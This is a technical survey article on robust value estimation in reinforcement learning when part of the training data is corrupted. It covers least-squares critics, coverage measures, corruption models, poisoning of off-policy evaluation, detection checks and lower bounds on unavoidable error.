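# Robust value estimation in reinforcement learning when a fraction of the training data is corrupted

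## Fitting value functions by regression, and how the data can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over a series of steps to maximize total reward. Many of its methods estimate how good each action is by regression, fitting a function to recorded rewards plus a prediction of the reward still to come. Robust value estimation aims to keep this fit accurate when a fault or an attacker has altered a fraction of the records. It combines reinforcement learning with robust statistics, which studies estimation from partly bad data. Much of the work concerns offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, and the rest concerns online learning, where the learner gathers data as it goes.

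### A small decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. For example, suppose a warehouse robot's battery is either charged or low, and at each step the robot works or recharges. Working on a charged battery earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low half of the time. Working on a low battery earns 0.2, and the battery stays low. Recharging earns 0, and the battery is charged at the next step. An episode lasts two steps, so the horizon H is 2.

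A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following π. The value V(s) of a state is the Q-function averaged over the actions that π would choose there. The Bellman equation ties each step h to the one after it:

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the value after the last step is zero. For the best policy, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions, so we can compute values backwards from the last step. At the robot's last step, working is worth 1 with a charged battery and 0.2 with a low one. At the first step, working with a charged battery is worth 1 + ½·1 + ½·0.2 = 1.6, and recharging is worth 1. With a low battery, working is worth 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and recharging is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the robot should recharge even though this gives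 no immediate reward.

Some papers treat problems without a fixed end. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step that passes before it is received, so the Bellman equation has γV in place of V.

### From the Bellman equation to least squares

A learner usually does not know the probabilities. Instead it has transitions, which are records (s, a, r, s′) of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. From each transition it can compute a regression target y = r + V̂(s′), where V̂(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. Over many visits to the same pair (s, a), the average of y approaches the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with V̂ in place of V. Regressing y on (s, a) therefore estimates the Q-function. The fitted estimate is called the critic.

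A linear critic describes each state-action pair by a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, the feature map, and predicts φ(s, a)ᵀw. Least squares picks the weights

ŵ = argmin over w of Σᵢ (rᵢ + V̂(sᵢ′) − φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²

The solution is ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) yᵢ, with Λ = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ + λI. The small constant λ keeps Λ invertible when the data barely cover some direction of the feature space. If each of the robot's four state-action pairs has its own coordinate and λ is zero, the fitted value for each pair is the average of its recorded targets. Suppose the robot works at the first step with a charged battery in ten records, and the battery ends charged in five and low in five. The target is 2 when the battery ends charged and 1.2 when it ends low, so the fitted value is 1.6, which is correct. Every target enters the sum at full size, so a single extreme target can change the fit greatly.

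Three families of methods use such fits:

- Value iteration sets V̂(s′) to the largest fitted Q-value in s′ and repeats the regression from the last step back to the first, a procedure that Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write as exactly this regularised least-squares problem.
- Policy evaluation holds a policy fixed and averages the fitted Q-values over that policy's actions.
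- Actor-critic methods alternate between evaluating the current policy and shifting it towards the actions that the critic rates highly; Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, build their regression targets in this way.

The target can also be the total reward of one run from (s, a) onwards, which does not require V̂. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this target. Targets that contain V̂ have their own weakness under corruption, because an error in the critic for step h + 1 enters the targets for step h, including those computed from uncorrupted records.

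### The linear MDP

Least squares can recover the Q-function only if some w represents it. The usual guarantee is the linear MDP assumption, under which a vector θ and a vector of d signed measures μ exist such that

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′)

The learner knows φ but neither θ nor μ. Substituting both into the expected target gives

E[r + V̂(s′) | s, a] = φ(s, a)ᵀ (θ + Σ_{s′} μ(s′)V̂(s′))

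with an integral in place of the sum when there are infinitely many states. Nothing in the bracket depends on s or a. The expected target is therefore linear in φ whatever V̂ happens to be, even if V̂ is badly wrong. Jin and colleagues also prove that the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ under this assumption. A problem with finitely many states and actions always qualifies: give each pair its own coordinate, as in the robot example, and d is the number of pairs.

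In their policy-gradient work, Zhang and colleagues assume only that every policy's Q-function is linear. This is enough when the regression targets are total rewards from actual runs. Value iteration needs r + V̂(s′) to be linear for an arbitrary V̂, which this assumption does not guarantee by itself.

### Two measures of coverage

The damage a few corrupted records can do depends on how many clean records cover similar states and actions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses two measures of this coverage. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs in the clean data and Σ = E_ν[φφᵀ] the uncentered covariance of their features φ.

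Uniform coverage ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If ξ is positive, the clean data represent every feature direction. In the tabular case, Σ is diagonal and ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the clean data. Suppose 40 per cent of the robot's records show it working with a charged battery, 30 per cent recharging a charged battery, 20 per cent working with a low battery and 10 per cent recharging a low battery. Then ξ = 0.1.

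For any dataset whose feature vectors have norm at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d, because the d eigenvalues of Σ add up to E‖φ‖² ≤ 1 and ξ is the smallest of them. This limit is 0.25 for the robot's four pairs and 0.01 for 100 features. An error bound with ξ in the denominator therefore grows with the dimension even when the data are as balanced as possible.

The relative condition number κ asks for less. It compares the data with the pairs that one chosen comparison policy visits:

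κ = sup over w of (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ̃ is the feature covariance under the comparison policy and 0/0 counts as 0. In the tabular case κ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. Let the robot start charged and always work. Averaged over the two steps, it spends 75 per cent of its time working on a charged battery and 25 per cent working on a low one. Now take a dataset that never shows the recharging of a low battery, with shares of 50, 30, 20 and 0 per cent. Here ξ is zero, yet κ is the larger of 0.75/0.5 and 0.25/0.2, or 1.5. For a policy that does recharge a low battery, κ would be infinite.

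Guarantees usually bound the suboptimality gap, which is the value of the comparison policy minus the value of the learned one. A finite κ can be enough to bound the gap for that one comparison policy. Uniform coverage makes κ finite for every comparison policy, because κ is never more than 1/ξ. Definitions vary slightly. Tran and colleagues require coverage at each time step separately and define κ using only directions with few non-zero coordinates.

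### Four models of corruption

Robust statistics describes bad data through an imagined adversary who does as much harm as the model permits. A guarantee against the adversary also holds for any accident within the same limits. The causes, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), range from a data curator's errors to deliberate poisoning. The literature on value estimation mostly uses these four models:

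| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary may change | Limit | A fault of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination | The whole clean dataset | Everything in the chosen transitions or trajectories | A fraction ε of them | A logging error that overwrites records with unusual values |
| Huber contamination | The model, and in some versions the past; chance picks the bad samples | The content of the samples that chance picks | Probability ε for each sample | A broken sensor that cuts out at random |
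| Corrupted online episodes | The algorithm, the history, the current action and its true outcome | Reward and next state, at any step of a chosen episode | A fraction ε of the episodes | A malicious user of a chatbot |
| Total corruption | The current state and action, during collection | Reward and next state, at any step | Summed size ζ of the changes | A slightly miscalibrated reward sensor |

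In the strong model from Zhang and colleagues' offline work, the adversary can insert any tuple (s, a, r, s′), so it can falsify the features φ(s, a) as well as the targets. Tran and colleagues apply the same rule to whole trajectories, which are records of complete episodes. In the other three models, as described here, the adversary falsifies only the targets and leaves the current state and action intact. These models resemble the regression setting of *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), where only the responses are corrupted.

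*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) models Huber contamination by tossing one biased coin for the reward and another for the next state at every time step. When a coin comes up bad, the adversary may replace that reward or state with any value, including an unbounded reward, and may use the entire history to choose it. This gives the adversary somewhat more freedom than Huber's original model, in which the bad samples come independently from one fixed distribution.

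Zhang and colleagues motivate the online model with the example of a chatbot whose hostile user controls both the rewards and the course of the conversation. In this model, the adversary sees the learner's action and its true outcome before deciding whether to interfere.

Total corruption is the summed size of the corruptions, whereas the other models count corrupted samples. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, define the corruption of a record as the shift it causes in the expected target, r plus the expected value of s′, and let ζ be the sum of these shifts over all episodes and steps. For example, recording "charged" after the robot has worked on a low battery shifts the target by 0.8 at the first step, while confusing two states of equal value does not shift it. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in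 *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, use ζ for a different sum that includes a logarithmic term for false states and actions, so values of ζ from the two papers are not comparable.

All four models concern corrupted training data. Disturbances that affect a trained policy at deployment, such as the perturbed robot actions in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), are a separate problem.

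### Carrying a bound from one model to another

A guarantee against strong contamination carries over to Huber contamination almost unchanged. The guarantee must be applied with a slightly larger ε because the number of bad samples under Huber's model is random and has no cap, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes. With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.05, the count averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, so a strong-contamination bound for 6 per cent applies with near certainty. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) formalizes this rescaling for testing problems. Lower bounds carry over the other way, from Huber to strong contamination, because the Huber adversary is weaker.

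Turning a Huber guarantee into a guarantee against a strong adversary is harder, because a strong adversary chooses which good data to remove. If recharging a low battery makes up 3 per cent of the robot's records and ε is 0.05, a strong adversary can remove all of those records, whereas random corruption leaves about 95 per cent of them alone. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) gives a general way to convert a guarantee against adversaries who commit beforehand into one against adversaries who see the sample, by collecting a larger dataset and running the method on a random subsample. The bound on the larger dataset's size grows with the fourth power of the original size, so 1,000 samples become roughly 10¹² before further factors. The theorem also assumes independent samples. Whole episodes under one fixed policy meet that condition,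 but successive steps within an episode generally do not.

Some tasks unavoidably require more samples when the adversary can see the data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study how many samples it takes to tell whether a Gaussian distribution has mean zero. In high dimension, an adversary who sees the data raises that number by a factor of about 1/ε over one who doesn't, or a hundredfold at ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors. For linear regression, which is more relevant to a linear critic, they report that the two kinds of adversary appear to be equally powerful.

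The fraction of corrupted data depends on whether we count transitions or trajectories. If a fraction ε of equally long trajectories is bad, at most a fraction ε of the transitions is bad. But in episodes of 100 steps, corrupting 1 per cent of the transitions can spoil one step in every trajectory. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes made after collection, which stay local, from changes made during collection, which can alter everything later in the episode, so they count the latter by trajectory. In online learning, a bad episode also changes the policy that gathers the next one, and a bound for a fixed dataset does not cover this.

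Timing also changes what a given amount of total corruption can do. The clearest results are for linear bandits, one-step problems whose expected reward is linear in the features. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare two adversaries. If the adversary sees the action before corrupting the reward, they measure corruption by the shift in the reward of the action taken, summed over rounds to C. The best achievable loss over T rounds with d features is then of order d√T + dC. If the adversary does not see the action first, they use the largest shift on any action, summed to C∞, and the best achievable loss is of order d√T + √d·C∞. With 100 features, corruption is multiplied by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second. An adversary who sees the action can save the budget for rarely sampled actions, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial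 Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out.

If no altered record can shift its expected target by more than B, then corrupting a fraction ε of the transitions in n episodes of H steps gives ζ ≤ εnHB. Ye and colleagues use the conversion ε = ζ/(nH), which amounts to shifts of size 1, and describe fixed-fraction contamination as a special case of their model. This holds only for bounded changes. A single recorded reward of a billion counts as one corrupted record in ε but adds a billion to ζ, so ε puts no finite bound on ζ when corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large. If clean rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, clipping every recorded reward to that range restores a finite bound and leaves the clean rewards unchanged.

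Going from ζ to ε also loses information. In 1,000 episodes of ten steps, a sensor that adds 0.01 to every reward produces ζ = 100 and ε = 1, while 100 records that are each wrong by 1 produce ζ = 100 and ε = 0.01. ζ = 100 does imply that at most 1,000 records are off by 0.1 or more. Clipping does not help with false states and actions, which the strong adversary can alter but the adversary of Ye and colleagues cannot.

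## How corrupted transitions distort a least-squares fit

A least-squares critic depends linearly on its regression targets, so the effect of altered targets has an exact formula. Suppose first that an adversary changes rewards and next states but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. Let Δᵢ be the resulting change in target i, with Δᵢ = 0 for untouched records. Write φᵢ for φ(sᵢ, aᵢ), and from here on divide both Λ and the sum Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ by the number of records N. This leaves the fitted weights unchanged and makes Λ the empirical feature covariance, apart from the small regularisation term. Replacing each yᵢ by yᵢ + Δᵢ and subtracting the old weights gives the change in the estimate at any pair (s, a):

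bias(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ · (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢΔᵢ

Zhang and colleagues use this expression in their offline work to measure how much corruption can harm one Bellman update. The average of φᵢΔᵢ combines the effects of the changes on the fit. When records have similar features, changes of the same sign add up and changes of opposite sign cancel. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ divides the combined effect in each feature direction by the amount of data in that direction. The factor φ(s, a) then selects the part that affects the estimate at (s, a).

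In the tabular case, the bias at a state-action pair is the sum of the changes to its targets divided by the number of its records. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 transitions, 50 of which belong to one pair with a true target of 1, and an adversary changes ten of those 50 targets to 5. The changes add 10 × 4 = 40 to the sum of the targets, so the bias is 40/50 = 0.8 and the estimate rises from 1 to 1.8. The adversary has corrupted 1 per cent of the dataset but 20 per cent of this pair's records. The same ten changes at a pair with 500 records would produce a bias of 0.08. Changing a single one of the 50 targets to 1,000 would do more harm than all ten changes, because the average of 49 ones and 1,000 is about 21.

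For general features, suppose that φ(s, a) is a unit eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue ℓ, and that at most εN targets change, each by at most B. The bias is then at most Bε/ℓ. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, this bound is 0.04 when ℓ = 0.25 and 1 when ℓ = 0.01. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also bounds the bias by B√(ε/ℓ), which is smaller than Bε/ℓ when ℓ < ε.

The damage looks milder when averaged over the data's own distribution. Zhang and colleagues simulated a million records with three features, let the adversary corrupt 1 per cent of them, and shrank the variance of one feature towards zero. The largest bias the adversary could cause stayed bounded when averaged over test points from the same distribution, because such points seldom lie far along the low-variance direction. Tran and colleagues likewise bound only this averaged error when the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, because their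 bound on the weights becomes useless. Points far along the low-variance direction may be much more common under a learned policy than in the data, and the relative condition number κ measures how much more common they are under the comparison policy.

Corrupting a fixed fraction ε of the records produces the same bias at any dataset size N, although adding clean data does dilute a fixed number of bad records. Even so, *ADG* (2025), which describes a method for repairing corrupted offline datasets, cites earlier findings that corruption does more harm when data are limited. A likely reason is that a small dataset has more state-action pairs with only a few records.

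### Rewards, next states, and states or actions

A false reward changes its target by the full size of the error, which has no limit unless the learner clips rewards. If false rewards stay between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares is still partly protected. In their policy-gradient work, Zhang and colleagues restrict the weight vector to length W and prove that the mean squared prediction error is then at most 4(W² + WH)ε, plus a term that vanishes as data accumulate, where H is the effective horizon, roughly the longest run that the sampling produces. The root-mean-square error is therefore of order √ε. No similar bound holds for unbounded rewards. In their experiments, flipping and enlarging the rewards in 1 per cent of episodes was enough to make a standard learner fail.

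A false next state changes the target by V̂(s̃′) − V̂(s′), where s̃′ is the state in the altered record. This change cannot exceed the range of V̂. In their offline analysis, Zhang and colleagues allow a change of up to 2H when a bounded reward and the next state are altered together. The limit depends on keeping V̂ bounded. If an unclipped critic assigns a state a value of 21 because of one huge reward, a false next state pointing there can add about 21 to another state-action pair's target.

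A false state or action changes φᵢ, which changes both Λ and the push. The bias formula still works if we use the corrupted features throughout and let Δᵢ be the recorded target minus the clean critic's prediction at those features. Some analyses exclude this case. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies environments that react to the deployed policy, assumes correct states and actions "for technical simplicity".

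A critic with one feature and no regularisation shows how much this can matter. Of 100 points, 99 have feature 0.1 and target 0.1, so the correct slope is 1. The last point is (1, −1). The fitted slope is

(99 × 0.01 − 1) / (99 × 0.01 + 1) = −0.01/1.99 ≈ −0.005

Corrupting one per cent of the data has removed the relationship between feature and value from the fit. If the adversary had changed only the last point's target to −1 and left its feature at 0.1, the slope would have been 0.89. The average prediction error is still small, because the critic is off by only about 0.1 at the 99 clean points, a squared error of 0.01, which is of order ε. But if a policy reaches a state with feature 1, the critic's error there is about 1.

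The false point has this effect because of its leverage. The leverage of record i is

hᵢ = φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ / N

By the bias formula, changing target i by Δ moves the fitted value at that record by hᵢΔ, where hᵢ is the record's leverage. Without regularisation, leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to the number of features d. The false point above has a leverage of 0.50, against 0.005 for each clean one. In the tabular case, a record's leverage is one divided by the number of records for its state-action pair. If a dataset has no genuine record of the robot recharging a low battery, one false record of that action has a leverage of 1 and alone determines the estimate. False features need different repairs from false targets.

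### How errors pass from one fit to the next

Suppose corruption biases each fit in an H-step problem by at most β. The critic for the last step is then off by at most β. The critic for the step before has its own bias plus this error, which enters through V̂, so it can be off by up to 2β, and the critic for the first step by up to Hβ. With β = 0.1, the error can reach 1 over ten steps. In a discounted problem the bound is β/(1 − γ), which for β = 0.1 is 1 when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99.

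Suppose false rewards raise the warehouse robot's last-step estimate for working on a low battery from 0.2 to 1.2. Even though every first-step record is correct, the estimated value of working on a low battery at the first step becomes 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, which exceeds the value of 1 for recharging. The robot therefore works twice and earns 0.4 instead of 1.

Taking the maximum over actions favours upward errors. Lowering the estimate of the best action reduces the state's value only to that of the second-best action, but raising the estimate of a poor action can increase the state's value without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same effect in clean data with poor coverage, where the maximum selects actions missing from the data and the targets drift upwards. Reusing the data makes this bias worse. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021)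 describes "iterative error exploitation", in which repeated rounds of evaluation and improvement on one dataset become dependent, and starting each fit from the previous Q-function carries errors forward. Reward noise alone can produce it in a small gridworld.

The sum Hβ assumes that inherited errors do not grow on their way through the fit. Apart from sampling error, the linear MDP assumption ensures this: each fit averages the errors over next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest error. With weaker assumptions, errors can multiply. For a fixed policy π, write b for the change in the weights that altered rewards cause in each fit. The total error δ after t fits then obeys

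δ_t = b + γL δ_{t−1}, with L = Λ⁻¹ (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ φ(sᵢ′, π(sᵢ′))ᵀ

*Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) derives the equivalent expression for sampling noise and shows that the error grows geometrically if repeated multiplication by γL expands it. In a one-feature example where all true values are zero, every record has feature 0.5 and leads to a state with feature 1, so L = 2, and γL = 1.8 for γ = 0.9. If corrupted rewards add 0.1 to the weight at each fit, the error after ten fits is about 44.

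This can happen even with excellent coverage. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's Q-function is linear and that ξ equals 1/d, its largest possible value. It proves that any algorithm may still need on the order of (d/2)^H clean samples to evaluate one policy to a fixed accuracy, which is about 10¹⁰ for 20 features and ten steps. One of its two constructions has random rewards and the other has random transitions, so errors from either source can grow.

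Such growth also occurs in practice. In 2021 experiments, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues evaluated policies on six standard control tasks, using features from neural networks trained on those tasks. On a simulated walking task, adding two million samples from random behaviour to a million samples from the evaluated policy made the estimates worse, even though none of the data were corrupted.

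### Poisoning an estimate of a policy's value

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy gathered. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests how far an attacker can move such estimates by altering recorded state features. The attacker knows the data, the evaluated policy and the estimation method. It computes the derivative of the final estimate with respect to each record, called the record's influence, and selects the records with the largest influence. It then shifts each one in the most damaging direction, up to a size limit. The derivative only approximates the effect of a shift, so the damage found is a lower bound on the worst case.

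The study compared five estimators on simulated cancer and HIV treatment, two classic control tasks and a gridworld. Bellman residual minimisation fits a linear critic so that the two sides of the Bellman equation agree as closely as possible. Three importance-sampling methods average recorded rewards, giving more weight to runs that the evaluated policy would likely have produced. The fifth, a weighted doubly robust method, combines a critic with such weights.

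When 5 per cent of the HIV records were altered, each by at most half the typical distance between two states, the error was 334 per cent for Bellman residual minimisation, 118 per cent for the doubly robust method and below 2 per cent for all three importance-sampling methods. When the policy that gathered the data chose random actions more often, the errors of the first two methods rose to 427 and 1,489 per cent.

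The ranking did not hold in every domain. Errors for Bellman residual minimisation were below 1 per cent in three of the five domains. Weighted importance sampling had an error of 100 per cent on the Mountain Car task, though corruption barely affected it elsewhere, and an importance-sampling method without normalised weights had an error of billions of per cent on the Cartpole task. The paper is inconsistent about the share of records altered in this wider comparison, so its figures are better evidence of which methods can fail than of how much corruption makes them fail. A change of half the typical distance between states is also a substantial alteration to a record.

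A small error in a recorded feature can greatly change a critic fitted by Bellman residual minimisation. With one feature and one record, the critic's weight is r/(φ − γφ′), where r is the reward and φ and φ′ are the features of the current and next states. If φ = φ′ = 1, r = 1 and γ = 0.98, the discount factor in the HIV experiments, the weight is 1/0.02 = 50. Recording φ as 0.99 instead of 1 doubles the weight to 100.

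The direction of the changes mattered more than their size. Random changes within the same limit produced no significant error, as expected if changes of opposite sign cancel in the average of φᵢΔᵢ. In the cancer and HIV domains, shifting randomly chosen records in the most damaging direction was almost as effective as the full attack. In these tests, small random faults were far less dangerous than deliberate ones, though the tests did not include unbounded rewards.

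### Signs of corruption

Three checks take little computation: each record's residual (its target minus its fitted value), its leverage, and whether rewards and estimates fall within their possible ranges.

| Corruption | Residuals | Leverage | Value range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One huge reward | Very large, unless the pair has few records | Unchanged | Reward outside its range |
| Moderate false rewards at a rare pair | Elevated for clean and false records alike | Unchanged | Often normal |
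| False next state | Moderate | Unchanged | Usually normal |
| False state or action with unusual features | Often small | High | Features may be out of range |
| Rare records replaced by copies of common ones | Normal | Nearly normal | Normal |
| Error inherited from a later step | Normal | Normal | Normal until the error is large |

Residuals are an unreliable way to detect corrupted records because those records influence the fit. A record's residual equals (1 − hᵢ) times its distance from a fit to all the other records, where hᵢ is its leverage. In the 100-point example, the false point is 2 away from the line through the clean points, and its residual is still about 1, ten times that of a clean point. If the 99 clean points are instead at (0.01, 0.01), the false point's leverage rises to 0.99 and the slope falls to −0.98. The false point's residual then shrinks to 0.0196, just below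 the 0.0198 of every clean point.

Corrupted records can distort a least-squares fit so that bad records look good, which statisticians call masking, or good records look bad, which they call swamping. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both in a simulation with 20 outliers among 200 cases. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) reports that the ten outliers in a well-known test dataset of 75 observations do not stand out in the least-squares residuals. In the tabular example, an adversary can easily cause swamping by changing 25 of the 50 targets from 1 to 5. The estimate is then 3 and every residual is 2 in size, so the residuals alone do not show which targets are false.

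High-leverage records are not always corrupted. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) distinguishes bad leverage points, which lie far from the pattern of most of the data, from good ones, which follow it and make the fit more accurate. In reinforcement learning, a good leverage point may be the only record of a rare but important action. Deleting every high-leverage record would remove the coverage most important for training the critic.

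The effect of removing a record from a least-squares fit depends on both its residual and its leverage. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, give formulas that compute this effect exactly for a linear critic without refitting it from scratch for each record. They applied the idea, with a nearest-neighbour critic, to 6,863 transitions from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Removing any one of six transitions changed the estimated policy value by more than 5 per cent. One of the six, which contained a single low blood-pressure reading, changed it by 29 per cent. A clinician judged the reading to be a measurement error or a harmless brief dip, and after the reading was corrected, the transition no longer had an unusually large influence. Another of the six had a misaligned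 time stamp.

Removing one record at a time fails when several false records pull the fit in the same direction. For example, with two false points at (1, −1) and 98 clean points at (0.01, 0.01), a least-squares line through the origin has slope −0.99, and deleting either false point only moves it to −0.98. Earlier work summarised in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) found that how strongly one point hides the effect of another depends on their residuals, their leverages and the overlap of their features.

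General-purpose anomaly detectors did poorly on the data poisoned by Lobo and colleagues. In the attack on the doubly robust method in the HIV domain, one detector found 47 per cent of the altered records but also flagged 16 per cent of the clean ones. Since 5 per cent of the data was altered, only about one in seven of the flagged records had been altered. A second detector found at most 8 per cent of the altered records in any of the three domains tested with that method.

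Range checks work best on raw rewards and on estimates before clipping, because clipping removes out-of-range values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an estimate of 1.8 must be wrong at the last step but is plausible when three steps remain. Errors inherited from later steps are harder to detect. In the robot example, every first-step target for working on a low battery is 1.4, so the residuals are zero. The false rewards can produce residuals only in the last-step fit.

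Some corruptions cannot be detected statistically. In their offline work, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a choice between two actions with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records show the first action, with 75 successes, and the other 900 show the second, with 450 successes. The first action may succeed 75 per cent of the time, or it may succeed 25 per cent of the time and an adversary has changed 50 of its failures into successes. The dataset is the same in both cases, but the first action is better only in the first case.

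## Working out the error that no method can remove

Some corrupted datasets fit two environments equally well. If the two environments have different best policies, every method does badly in at least one of them. Constructing such pairs gives lower bounds on the error that hold for every algorithm, even with unlimited data. These bounds rule out unrealistic accuracy targets before anyone chooses a method.

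### The lower bound for a fixed dataset

In their offline work, Zhang and colleagues prove that under strong contamination no method can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order dHε in every linear MDP with d features and horizon H. The proof uses a tabular problem with S states and A actions, so d = SA. At least one of the SA state-action pairs must make up 1/(SA) or less of the data. An adversary who directs all the corruption at that pair can alter a fraction SAε of its records.

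Suppose a one-step problem has 20 actions and a dataset of 10,000 records, and an adversary may alter a fraction ε = 0.01 of them, or 100 records. The rarest action, R, has at most 500 records, so the adversary can corrupt at least 100/500 = 0.2 of them. Two environments with rewards of 0 or 1 differ only in R, which always fails in one and succeeds 20 per cent of the time in the other. In both, a well-recorded action W succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the other 18 actions always fail.

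In the environment where R can succeed, its 500 records contain about 100 successes, and the adversary changes them all to failures. The data then look as if R always fails. Picking the worse action loses 0.1, whether that action is W or R. Choosing between them with a fair coin loses 0.05 on average in both environments, and no rule has a smaller worst-case average loss. By chance R may have more than 500 records or more than 100 successes, but the proof shows that, with probability at least 1/4, the adversary's budget is large enough to change every success. Collecting more data does not help, because the budget grows with the dataset.

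The factor H arises because the agent can repeat its mistake. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states in a tree that the agent can cross in about half the horizon or less, after which it can repeat one action until the episode ends. If seven of ten steps remain, the loss of 0.05 per step adds up to 0.35. The adversary must attack a state-action pair that the agent can repeat, but at least half of the pairs in the tree qualify, so this requirement changes the bound by at most a factor of two.

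The bound holds even if the learner chooses in advance how often to record each pair. Unbalanced data increase the error, because a pair with share p has an effective corruption fraction of ε/p. When ε reaches the smallest share, the adversary can falsify every record of some pair. For this reason, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues under uniform coverage is informative only if ε is at most ξ, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes a coverage constant of at least 5ε in its analysis of reward estimation. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the upper bound for 100 features is uninformative when ε exceeds 0.01.

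The adversary only has to falsify rewards, because the two environments have the same states and transitions. The false rewards lie within the normal range, so clipping does not remove them. The adversary must know which action is rarest but does not need to see the data.

Ordinary regression also gains little when the adversary corrupts only the responses. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* shows that, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best achievable error falls from order σε to about σε/√log(nε²/d) for large n. With 20 features, ε = 0.01 and a billion records, the error falls by a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

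Ye and colleagues adapt the proof to total corruption ζ and obtain a lower bound of order dζ/n for n episodes, which holds even if the learner knows ζ. With unit shifts, ζ = εnH, so the bound is again of order dHε.

### Why the bound grows with the number of features

Many results in robust statistics do not depend on the dimension in this way. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* gives an error of order 1/√n + ε for the median of one-dimensional Gaussian data, where ε is the corrupted fraction, and no estimator can improve on this rate. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of √(d/n) + ε. More data shrink the first term but not the second, which does not depend on d. Linear regression with corrupted features and responses has the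 same rate, according to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025).

Each Gaussian sample gives information about all d coordinates, but a transition in a tabular problem gives information about only one state-action pair. The learner has to estimate SA separate means from one pooled dataset, and the adversary chooses which mean to attack.

As with least squares, the error looks small when averaged over the data. In the example above, the estimate for R is wrong by 0.2 and R makes up 5 per cent of the data, so the average absolute error is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which equals ε. The average is ε for any number of actions, because an error of dε affects 1/d of the data.

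The scale of the features also matters. The dHε bound assumes feature vectors of norm at most 1, whereas Tran and colleagues let every coordinate range from −1 to 1. If the features are random vectors of plus and minus ones, ξ equals 1 in any dimension, because every record carries information about every coordinate. Tran and colleagues calculate that the error bound of Zhang and colleagues then grows with √d.

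### The lower bound for online learning

An online learner can collect more data on an action it has rarely tried, so the adversary cannot rely on any action staying rare. In their policy-gradient work, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound that does not grow with d. When a fraction ε of episodes is corrupted, for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best one.

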